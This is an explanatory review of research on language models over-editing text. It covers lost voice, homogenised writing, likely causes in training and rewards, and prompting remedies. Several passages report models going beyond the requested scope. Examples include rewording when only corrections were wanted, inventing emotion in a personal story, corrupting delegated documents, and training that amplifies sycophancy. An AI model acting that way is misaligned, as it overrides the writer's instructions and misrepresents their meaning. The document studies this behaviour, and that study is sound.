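An assistant can keep every claim in a text, as in the reworded traffic sentence, and still make it sound as if someone else wrote it. A writer's voice consists of the recurring choices of wording, rhythm and stance that let readers recognize the writer. Replacing one word rarely changes it, so researchers count small habits across whole texts and compare the counts before and after a model rewrites the texts.

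### Turning voice into numbers

Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are a traditional starting point for measuring a writer's voice. They appear in every text, whatever its topic, and people seldom choose them deliberately, so their frequencies partly reflect the writer's habits. Other common measures are contractions, first-person pronouns, sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary diversity.

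One small edit can change several of these at once. The table compares "The rule was late. The rule was expensive. The rule was wrong." with "The rule was late, expensive and wrong."

| Measure | Three sentences | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 4 words | 7 words |
| Function words | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Different words, as a share of all words | 6 of 12 (50%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

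Vocabulary diversity doubles, though the only new word is "and". A high score can just mean that the writer doesn't repeat words, even for emphasis. Longer texts also score lower on this simple ratio because common words recur, so researchers often use versions that adjust for length.

Authorship attribution software picks the most likely author of a text from a list, and authorship verification software decides whether two texts have the same author. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, trained models for both tasks on emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 people. On human writing, the verification models were right 88 to 91 percent of the time, so ordinary writers have measurable habits. But attribution also depends partly on topic, and each journalist tends to cover particular subjects. When a language model wrote news articles from summaries, with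 no sample of the journalist's work, the attribution models still put the right journalist among their top five candidates at least 84 percent of the time.

None of these measures show whether a joke still works or whether a friend would recognize the writer. They also count habitual mistakes as part of the voice. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. Edits that introduced typos or unusual punctuation tended to raise the software's rating of how closely the text matched the person's own writing. A copy edit that only corrects errors can therefore lower a voice score. The software's ratings also correlated only weakly (0.24) with the writers' own sense of whether a text sounded like them.

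### Three hundred personal stories

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories came from Reddit, oral-history recordings and other collections. Each model rewrote each story under three instructions, which produced 2,700 rewrites:

- "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning."
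- "Please rewrite the following story."
- "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone."

Van Nuenen scored the rewrites on 13 markers and reported the changes as Cohen's d, which compares the size of a change with the ordinary variation between texts:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. For contractions, pronouns and emotion words, van Nuenen divided by the spread of the individual changes instead, so those figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. The table shows nine of the markers under the first instruction, averaged over the three models.

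| Marker | Change | d |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Function words | −8% | −1.13 |
| Sentence length | +7% | +0.33 |
| Word length | +9% | +1.50 |
| Emotion words | +14% | +0.58 |
| Vocabulary diversity (adjusted for length) | +53% | +1.59 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +326% | +1.12 |

All three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction, whether they were told to improve the story or only to rewrite it. The rise in dashes looks very large because most of the originals had none. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent.

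In one story about a breakup, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". The meaning is the same, but the sentence is stiffer. Stories transcribed from speech lost far more of their contractions than written recollections did, which suggests the models edit different kinds of writing towards one fairly formal style.

Some of the changes affect the writer's reasoning as well as their voice. The rewrites had fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", and more phrases such as "looking back". If a model deletes a "because" without making the connection another way, the text loses a reason as well as part of the writer's style. Van Nuenen treats the changes as mainly stylistic because the embeddings of the originals and rewrites were similar, but similar embeddings can't show whether the rewrites kept each reason.

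The study doesn't show over-editing in the strict sense, because none of its three instructions asked only for corrections, and "improve" and "rewrite" both permit rewording. It also had no human editor for comparison, and a person improving a hurried Reddit post would probably add commas too. Still, the results show what a writer risks by typing "improve this" when they want only the mistakes fixed.

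### Asking for the voice to be kept

The third instruction does limit the rewording, at least in principle. It reduced the average size of the effect by 32 percent.

| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | "Improve", preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

These are average effect sizes, ignoring direction. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without the voice instruction than either of the other models did with it, so the choice of model mattered more than the instruction.

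The direction of change mostly stayed the same, except that GPT-5.4 and Claude now added a few contractions and shortened sentences instead of removing contractions and lengthening sentences. This also changes the writer's voice, since the writer hadn't asked for more contractions.

Van Nuenen suggests that the instruction limits what models add more than what they remove. The models' effects on emotion words and word length shrank by about 55 percent, but their effects on first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10 to 15 percent. Contractions don't fit this explanation well, because the models normally remove them, yet the instruction almost eliminated that loss on average. This is possibly because contractions are an obvious sign of informality, while hardly anyone notices the proportion of function words.

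Telling Claude to preserve the writer's voice can also backfire. One writer described messaging a stranger whose username suggested distress, and feeling happy to have helped. Given this instruction, Claude added the line "Something inside me shifted" and a passage on how quietly that happiness settles. The edit made the story more emotional, but Claude invented most of the emotion. Van Nuenen chose this example for its strong effect, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

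### Recovering the original voice

To test whether a rewrite kept its source's style, van Nuenen had software compare it with all 300 originals and pick the closest. The comparison used average word length and the variety of short letter sequences, not the subject of the story. Under the first instruction, the software found the right original for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's. Guessing would succeed 0.3 percent of the time.

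A second method, based on the most frequent words, gave similar results of 15.7, 2.3 and 0.3 percent. The low figures are hard to interpret on their own, because van Nuenen doesn't report how often the software could match a story after a light human correction. Texts of 244 words also give these methods little data. The difference between the models is more informative, because their rewrites of the same stories were tested the same way.

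A writer could try to restore their voice by hand, but the experiment by Baumler and colleagues suggests that this only partly works. Participants edited a model's draft rather than their own. Their edits brought the drafts closer to their unassisted writing, but the results still resembled the model's prose more than their own. Yet participants judged the edited drafts to be as much in their own style as the texts they had written alone.

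The measured gap may be too large, because the unassisted texts were written for different tasks. For instance, the software might have compared someone's edited apology with their wedding vows. The writers may also have cared about different features from those the software detects. But if they did overlook the model's habits, a writer who skims an assistant's edits will probably overlook them too.

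### Whether writers are becoming more alike

If models pull every text towards the same style, different people's writing should become more similar. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, examined this in seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts. Its best-known result is that rewriting by models reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent. Variance measures how widely texts are spread around their average, so lower variance means the texts became more alike. The complexity score averages four measures of vocabulary variety and one of the distance between grammatically connected words.

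That result comes from a controlled experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, which are now old models, rewrote 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers. All the original texts were written before ChatGPT's release. The table shows the change in variance for two of the twelve instructions, calculated from the rounded published figures.

| Model | Abstracts, "rephrase" | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, "rephrase" | Stories, grammar |
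|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

The published range covers only statistically significant falls, so it leaves out the 16 percent fall and the 23 percent rise. It should apparently start at 18 percent, since the paper reports that fall as significant. The grammar instruction is the closest to a request for correction, but it called for rewriting the text and making "other revisions that are necessary", which allows almost anything.

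About 778,000 of the texts come from a separate, observational part of the study, in which Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance of writing complexity trended downwards in all three. It had already been falling in the abstracts, and the decline became steeper. The share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news.

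These trends fit the idea that models make writing more uniform, but they can't establish it, because the people posting and their subjects may also have changed. The 21 to 50 percent fall was measured in the experiment, not across all 880,000 texts. A reader could easily assume otherwise from Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, because it gives the total number of texts and then the fall.

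Sourati et al. also tested how well software could infer authors' traits, such as age, personality and political affiliation, from their writing. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points after rewriting. For age group, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. When it was wrong, the software more often mistook authors for older people, men or Democrats. But the software was trained on the original texts, so it may have done worse partly because the rewritten prose was unfamiliar, and software trained on rewrites might do better.

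The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting removed particular clues to identity. Extraverts used slightly more pronouns in the original essays, but the correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055 after rewriting. Sourati et al. count this link as weakened because it is no longer statistically significant, though the two figures are almost the same. The link between age and words about the future weakened more clearly, from −0.09 to −0.037. Other links, such as the one between neuroticism and negative-emotion words, remained intact.

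### Who gains from standard prose

Some researchers may welcome more uniform writing because reviewers would otherwise mark down their papers for their English. In *Bridging Language Barriers*, Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) find that language models have made native and non-native English-speaking researchers more alike in the diversity of their vocabulary, and they describe the wider promise as lowering a language barrier. Some of the falling variance in computer science abstracts could be part of the same change.

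Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the signs of a writer's identity could also protect people by making surveillance and discrimination harder. But they worry that employers will come to expect polished prose and pass over applicants who write distinctively without a model's help.

People whose usual style is furthest from the standard probably lose the most. In van Nuenen's study, the stories that began as speech changed most. Baumler et al. saw participants add British spellings and religious language to the model's drafts by hand, including a passage from a Church of England eulogy. Writers who already sound like the model have less to add. Neither van Nuenen nor Sourati et al. measured dialect directly, so it is still uncertain how much of it models erase. Erasing dialect can remove meaning as well as identity, as with "She been married".

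A second-language writer can get much of the benefit of an assistant's edits while keeping most of their own voice. Correcting "I want explain" to "I want to explain" doesn't require longer words, more dashes or fewer pronouns. Unidiomatic phrases are harder to handle, because the writer may want them gone even if they are grammatical. Someone might want fully standard prose for a grant application but not for a letter to a friend, and only they can tell the assistant which they want.

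### Giving the model samples of the writer's work

Showing the model other things the person has written may also help protect their voice. Wang and colleagues had models write texts from summaries, with and without five samples of the original author's writing. With the samples, the share of texts that authorship verification software attributed to that author rose from about 85 to 96 percent for emails, but only from about 9 to 19 percent for blogs. Going from two samples to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic made the imitation worse, perhaps because those samples showed too little of the writer's range.

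Describing a writer's style in words is of limited help. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) had a model fill in a profile of 28 features, such as hedging, sentence length and habits to avoid. The profile helped when the model wrote a draft from real samples and then used the profile to revise it. Writing from the profile alone was worse in all 27 comparisons. People also departed from their own profiles. One researcher's profile included advice to avoid the first person, but their real abstract contained "we propose". An assistant that enforced this profile to preserve the researcher's style would edit out wording the researcher had chosen.

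Samples of a writer's work can also affect how much the result feels like their own. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people use an editor that suggested one sentence at a time. Using the suggestions lowered their sense of ownership by about 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Basing the suggestions on a sample of the person's writing restored about 0.43 points.

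In all three studies, models wrote new text. Wang et al. had them work from summaries, Patel et al. from material such as a paper's title or a product rating, and Zhang et al. from a request for the next sentence. None of the studies gave a model samples of a person's writing and then asked it to correct that person's own draft, so they show that samples improve imitation, but not that samples protect a writer's voice during editing.

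Samples may also be less useful in editing because the model already has one in the draft. The models in van Nuenen's study had each writer's story and still made it more formal, so a lack of information about the voice can't have been the only problem. Samples might still help with doubtful cases. If a writer starts sentences with "And" throughout ten earlier emails, the assistant has good reason to leave the next "And" alone.

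But better imitation of a writer's style could make unwanted changes, including substantive ones, easier to accept without noticing. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the share of AI-written text in people's drafts was about five percentage points higher when the suggestions were personalized, though people may have accepted more because the suggestions were better.

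## Why models change more than they were asked to

Models from different companies over-edit in similar ways, so they probably share the causes. The possible causes are how models produce text, what they learned from ratings and examples, and how they interpret a request. Several of these could contribute at once, and few experiments separate their effects. One experiment on Wikipedia articles is relevant to most of these causes.

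### The Wikipedia neutrality study

Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, so its volunteer editors often remove loaded words from articles. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 200 passages that editors had revised for neutrality and had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, revise the original versions. The prompt included Wikipedia's guidelines. In some runs, GPT-4 first critiqued the passage, and in some, the prompt also told it to edit only what was necessary.

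Not counting common words such as "the", GPT-4 added or removed about 14 words per passage, and the editors about four. The table compares the words that GPT-4 and the editors removed.

| Instructions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Revise, editing only what is necessary | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Critique, then revise | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Critique, then revise, editing only what is necessary | 0.36 | 0.82 |

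On average, GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that the editors removed, but only 37 percent of its removals matched theirs. It also added more words than it cut, while the editors mostly cut.

One passage said that, unfortunately, few residents of Java use a certain language, especially because they think it is out of date. The editor changed only "Unfortunately". GPT-4 also changed "especially" to "possibly", which weakens the explanation. After writing a critique, it replaced the explanation with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences", which hardly explains why so few people use the language.

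Some of the extra changes were improvements. One article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is even less cautious, while GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat". In a passage about a wrestler, GPT-4 removed the word "gimmick", which the editor had kept. That removal counts as a mistake in the precision figures because they are based on one editor's choices, with no other edits accepted as correct.

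Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 crowdworkers the original passages with both revisions, without saying who had made which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70 percent of the time and as more fluent 61 percent of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn to produce likely text, which reads smoothly, and because preference training then teaches them to write what people in general like. They didn't test either explanation, but other research is relevant to both.

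### A pull towards likely wording

A chat model edits a text by writing all of it again, so it can replace the writer's phrase wherever another phrase is more probable under the model. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* attributes overcorrection to training on next-token prediction and to the flexibility models gain from learning to follow instructions, but doesn't test this explanation.

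If the explanation is right, models should make fewer changes to text they already assign a high probability, and they do seem to. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes Raidar, which detects AI writing by having a model rewrite a passage and measuring how much the passage changes. Models change human writing more than AI writing, and *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) presents another detector based on the same difference. However, AI writing tends to have fewer errors, so there is less to fix, and these detectors have the model rewrite text rather than correct it.

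If this explanation is right, many unneeded changes should also be part of the model's most likely output rather than random slips. In the Wikipedia study, GPT-4 ran at a temperature of zero, which removes chance, and still made more than three times as many changes as the editors. Chance also contributes, since Goto and colleagues reduced overcorrection by having a model correct each sentence several times and keeping only the edits that most versions shared.

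A third prediction is that models should do less damage if they can edit part of a document without regenerating the rest. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with real documents from 52 professional fields. The models did a task and then undid it, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and then merging them again, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After ten of these round trips, three of the best models available in early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content.

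Four models repeated the test with tools for reading and writing files and running code, and did worse by an average of six percentage points. But they often used the tools to write out whole files again, so the comparison is weak evidence about targeted edits. The tasks were also much bigger than correcting a few commas. Chat models usually regenerate text, but none of these studies measured how much over-editing that causes.

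### Raters who reward polish

If the raters in preference training prefer polished prose, the model will learn to polish, even when the user asked only for corrections.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters prefer familiar wording. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with both answers in a pair rated equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, considered its wording more probable. The paper describes a rating as

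rating = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

plus some noise. If α were zero, familiarity wouldn't matter. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Zhang and colleagues then worked out that, among equally good answers, training on such ratings raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose, with invented figures, that before this training a model correcting the traffic sentence writes "cut" two times in three and keeps the writer's "reduce" one time in three. If the power is 3, training raises the odds of "cut" over "reduce" from 2:1 to 8:1, and the model keeps "reduce" only one time in nine.

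The same formula can preserve the writer's wording. If the model already favors copying "reduce" because the user asked it only to fix typos, training makes it copy the word even more reliably. A preference for familiar wording therefore explains over-editing only where the model already favored changing the word.

Developers often train a scoring model, called a reward model, on raters' choices, and this model can add biases of its own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon. They compared the choices of four reward models and three chat models with people's choices. The models chose the wordier answer about 60 percent of the time and the one formatted as a list about 90 percent of the time. Overall, they disagreed with the human majority in 39 percent of cases.

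On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model tended to give higher scores to answers with them (0.36). Small imbalances in the training data may partly explain this. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54 percent of the time when the other answer had none. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are also sensitive to the writing styles of particular models, which can push training towards "familiar" phrasing instead of quality.

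These audits used answers to questions or other prompts, not edits. A direct audit would give a reward model the request "fix the typos" with two responses, one that only corrects the typos and one that also rewords the text, and check which it scores higher.

### Comparing models before and after training

Developers of some open models publish a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage the writing changes. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write 1,389 very short stories. They measured how surprising each story was to the other family's base model. After supervised fine-tuning, the stories were 9 percent less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 25 percent less for Zephyr. Preference training didn't make them any less surprising.

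This suggests that example answers, rather than raters, made the writing more predictable. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which models kept their diversity through supervised fine-tuning and lost it in preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can make output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since a set of stories can be predictable in style but varied in content.

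*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest overall to human style. But all these studies had models write new text. None of them compared a base model with its trained versions on the same correction task, which would be the most useful test of the causes discussed so far.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run with OLMo-2. Researchers could give each version the same error-free sentences and count the changes it makes. They would include a few worked examples in the prompt, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. If the base model already made many changes, pretraining would be the likely cause. A jump after supervised fine-tuning would suggest that the example answers were responsible, and one after preference training would suggest the ratings were.

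### What expert writers preferred

The crowdworkers in the Wikipedia study preferred a model's edits, but experts may not. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 trained creative writers to edit 1,057 model-written paragraphs, mostly literary fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits, removing faults such as clichés, needless explanation and overly ornate prose.

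Twelve of the writers then ranked three unlabelled versions of 200 paragraphs, with three writers judging each set. A rank of 1 is best.

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.5 |
| Edited by a model | 2.0 |
| Unedited | 2.5 |

For half of the paragraphs, a writer had already marked the faulty passages for the model to rewrite. The model's average rank was the same when it had to find faulty passages itself, so its weakness was probably in the rewriting.

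The two studies don't show that expertise alone explains the difference in taste. One used encyclopedia passages and the other used literary paragraphs, and the expert judges had also edited paragraphs for the project. The experts ranked the unedited text last, so they weren't rewarding restraint. Because a model had written the literary paragraphs, the edits couldn't distort a human author's meaning.

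Neither study asked writers to judge the edits to their own texts. Readers can say which version they prefer to read, and experts can say which is better written, but only the writer can say whether a version still means what they intended and whether they wanted it reworded at all.

### Rewards built from readers' preferences

If raters don't know what a writer meant, a reward built from their choices can't favor the version that preserves that meaning. Suppose one writer of "The council has no approved the rule" meant "now approved" and another meant "not approved". Raters who see only the two corrected versions can't tell which writer they are reading, so their scores will be the same in both cases. The model then learns to choose the correction raters usually prefer, which will be wrong for one of the two writers.

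Collecting more ratings of the same kind won't help, because none of them contain the missing information. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* similarly notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve raters' bias towards conventional answers.

Training can also turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose that raters prefer the reworded traffic sentence to the minimal one 60 percent of the time, and that the model rewords one time in ten before training. In the standard model of pairwise choice, a 60 percent preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of rewording by e^(0.405/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 58, and the model would reword about 87 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and real training may stop well short of the optimum.

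*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this kind of amplification for a different fault, agreeing with users who are wrong. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. The same reasoning should apply to rewording, though the paper doesn't test it on edits.

Showing raters the original text isn't enough. The crowdworkers in the Wikipedia study saw the original passage and the marked changes, and still preferred GPT-4's versions. But Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them which version was more neutral and which was more fluent. The crowdworkers might have chosen differently if asked which version made only the requested changes. Raters who see the request and the original can judge fairly well whether a change was allowed, but where the original is ambiguous, only its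 author can say what it means.

A comparison of whole answers also doesn't show why the rater preferred one. Chakrabarty and colleagues object that two answers can differ in many ways and both be bad, yet the rater still has to choose one. A rater might choose a reworded text only because the minimally edited one missed a comma, and training would then reward the model for the rewording as well.

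### Training data that mixes corrections with rewrites

A model trained on many kinds of editing under similar instructions may blend them. Public editing data covers a wide range of edits. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) lists simplifying, paraphrasing, making a text more formal, and improving fluency and coherence among the instructions used to train CoEdIT, a text editing system. If many of the examples for "fix this" also contain rewording, the model will learn that fixing includes rewording.

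*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* provides the best evidence that training data matters. It describes training Gemma 2, a small Google model, on three versions of the same learner data and testing each resulting model on the BEA-2019 development sentences.

| Training examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7 | 58.8 |
| Also the sentences that needed no change | 69.0 | 57.1 |
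| Also the corrected sentences, paired with themselves | 71.4 | 53.4 |

A model trained only on sentences that needed correcting learns to find something to change. In a direct test, adding unchanged sentences to the training data raised precision by more than ten points but lowered recall somewhat.

It doesn't test the effect of mixing corrections with rewrites, because all three versions used the same corrections. Testing that would require comparing two sets of training examples for the same sentences, one with minimal corrections and the other with some fluency edits mixed in. The explanation is even harder to check for commercial chat models, because developers generally don't publish their editing examples.

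### Treating an edit as a request for the best version

A model may also interpret "edit this" as "make this as good as you can". In many conversations that would be right, since people who ask for help with a text often want it improved. On this view, the model changes too much because it has misjudged the permitted scope, not because it has failed to control its changes.

Models make fewer changes when requests are more specific, which is consistent with their misunderstanding vague ones. In the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays' embeddings much less when asked to revise for grammar than under the "minimal" instruction, which told them to rewrite the essay at a similar length. But misunderstanding does not seem to be the whole cause, because models still change too much when told to edit only what is necessary. In the Wikipedia study, that instruction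 raised GPT-4's precision only from 0.37 to 0.47 when it revised without a critique, and also caused it to miss more of the words that editors had removed.

GPT-4 may have interpreted "necessary" broadly, so the result doesn't rule out a misunderstanding. A model that understood the request but had a trained habit of polishing would behave in much the same way. Researchers could try to distinguish the two causes by asking the model to list the permitted kinds of change before it edits. If the list is right and the edit still goes beyond it, misunderstanding was probably not the cause. Until someone does this, the explanation is a plausible conjecture.

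### No agreed definition of an error

Even a model that tries to fix only errors needs a standard for what an error is. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates overcorrection with the sentence "My advice to any one start learn this sport to become carefully". The reference correction has "anyone starting learning this sport is to become careful". A model wrote "anyone who is starting to learn this sport is to be careful", and the paper counts its extra changes as unnecessary. Many editors would disagree, because "starting learning" sounds wrong to them.

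If models supply their own standards, different models should make different mistakes on the same text. Ashkinaze and colleagues found this when they asked three models to label passages as biased or neutral. Half of the passages were biased, but without examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 83 percent of all the passages as biased. A Mistral model erred toward neutral, and GPT-4 was balanced. GPT-4 labelled one neutral passage as biased because it contained the word "hypocrite", though the passage was only reporting that an advertisement had called Obama one.

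Giving the models Wikipedia's full definition of neutrality hardly helped. Their accuracy averaged 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and didn't differ significantly between definitions. Ten labelled examples brought GPT-3.5's share of "biased" labels down to 59 percent but did little for its accuracy. A written definition may therefore not be enough to replace a model's own standard. Neutrality is harder to define than a spelling mistake, though, so a definition might work better for grammar.

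Li and colleagues used a prompt for Chinese text that lists what doesn't count as an error, including problems of fluency, politeness, sentence length and style. Karpo and Chernodub instead gave models a list of error types. Both approaches are based on the idea that models overcorrect partly because nobody has told them how to distinguish errors from matters of taste.

### Larger models and reasoning

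Larger models are better at keeping a document's content intact. After ten round trips in the document tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 10 out of 100, GPT-5 Mini scored 45, and GPT-5 scored 48. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 72, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 81.

Reasoning made no obvious difference. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 48, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored 50. But these models differ in other ways, and the scores measure lost or corrupted content, not unrequested polishing, such as rewording every sentence of a report while keeping its figures intact.

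Extra thinking may even make light editing worse. GPT-4 made more changes to the Wikipedia passages when it wrote a critique first, possibly because a model that looks for faults finds more of them. Li and colleagues also warn that step-by-step reasoning can increase overcorrection, though they then train a reasoning model for this task. Today's reasoning models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the GPT-4 result may not apply to them. The fairest test would compare large and small versions of one current model on error-free prose, with reasoning on and off.

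## Limiting edits with instructions and voting

If a model over-edits partly because it has no clear limit on what to correct, the easiest remedy is to state that limit, usually with a preservation instruction, a sentence in the request telling the model to keep everything that doesn't need to change. Developers who reach a model through their own software can also add worked examples, send many sentences at once, or run the same request several times and keep only the edits that most runs share. None of these methods requires retraining the model.

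### Four ways to ask for a correction

Karpo and Chernodub compared prompts on the 4,384 BEA-2019 development sentences, using six commercial models and the small open model Qwen3-8B. The prompts combined four ingredients:

- A plain request for the sentence with its grammar and spelling errors fixed, or a copy of it if there are none.
- A ban on paraphrase, with rules to make the smallest possible edit and to leave fluency and style alone.
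- Eight worked examples, each a learner's sentence with an annotator's correction. Two of the eight needed no change.
- A list of the 25 types of error that ERRANT distinguishes, with a short example of each.

The table shows precision (P), recall (R) and F0.5, all multiplied by 100, for two of the models. Each request contained one sentence.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6: P | R | F0.5 | Qwen3-8B: P | R | F0.5 |
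|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Ban on paraphrase | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 27.6 | 46.7 |
| Ban and list | 67.9 | 33.9 | 56.6 | 52.6 | 27.5 | 44.5 |
| Ban and examples | 66.1 | 40.6 | 58.8 | 58.1 | 30.1 | 49.0 |
| Ban, examples and list | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 |

The ban on paraphrase made both models much more restrained, but it also removed many good edits. With only the plain request, Claude Opus 4.6 made about 51 edits that matched the reference corrections and 38 that didn't, for every 100 edits in the reference. With the ban, it made 31 that matched and 13 that didn't. Losing about 25 superfluous edits and 20 good ones left its F0.5 almost unchanged. The other six models gained between 1 and 11 points. A careful writer with few errors would probably accept the loss of some good edits, but a learner who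 wants every error found might not.

Worked examples recovered some of the lost corrections. With the ban and the examples, Claude Opus 4.6 made 41 matching edits and 21 superfluous ones. But examples also pass on the annotators' habits. One of the eight corrections introduces a new mistake, "than say saying something stupid". Another changes "faster respond" to "rapid response", although "faster response" would have been a smaller edit.

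### What a list of errors can do

Adding the list to the examples slightly raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly lowered those of the other five models. Differences this small may be noise, since Karpo and Chernodub ran each setting only once. They report two precision scores for Qwen3-8B with the same prompt and one sentence per request, 57.8 and 55.1.

Karpo and Chernodub suggest that the strongest models treat the list as a limit, while it distracts the others. The contents of the list may also explain why it didn't help more. Nearly any word replacement fits one of ERRANT's types, even changing "may" to "will". The list's examples include changing "big" to "wide" and "eats" to "can eat", and one type covers errors that need "minimal paraphrasing". A model has to determine whether the original word was wrong, and the list gives it little help in doing so.

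A list that includes prohibitions seems to work better. *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested a prompt that listed 16 types of error, some conventions of Ukrainian, and things not to change. This prompt raised GPT-5.4's precision to 57 percent, from 37 percent with a plain request, while recall stayed at 63 percent. The plain request was in English and the detailed prompt was in Ukrainian, but the language probably doesn't explain the gain, because a plain request in Ukrainian lowered precision to 33 percent.

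Detailed rules may also cause a model to miss some types of error. The best setup in the Ukrainian study scored zero on prepositions, conjunctions and the choice between active and passive verbs. The weakest setup, which used a plain request, corrected some errors of each type. The two setups used different models, so the prompt may not be the only cause.

### Correcting many sentences at once

Karpo and Chernodub originally batched sentences to save time and money. The software numbers the sentences, sends them in one request and splits the numbered answers afterwards. Karpo and Chernodub found that most models also made fewer changes this way. The table compares one sentence per request with 120 sentences per request, using the prompt with the ban, examples and list.

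| Model | Left untouched, 1 sentence | Left untouched, 120 | Recall, 1 | Recall, 120 | F0.5, 1 | Best F0.5 (batch size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 80.7% | 32.8 | 11.4 | 48.5 | 50.7 (5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 50.5% | 52.5 | 37.8 | 57.5 | 58.4 (15) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 51.3% | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.3 | 60.5 (15) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.6% | 48.0% | 36.5 | 40.7 | 54.8 | 58.2 (60) |
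| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.2% | 34.8% | 53.1 | 53.3 | 54.4 | 55.7 (30) |

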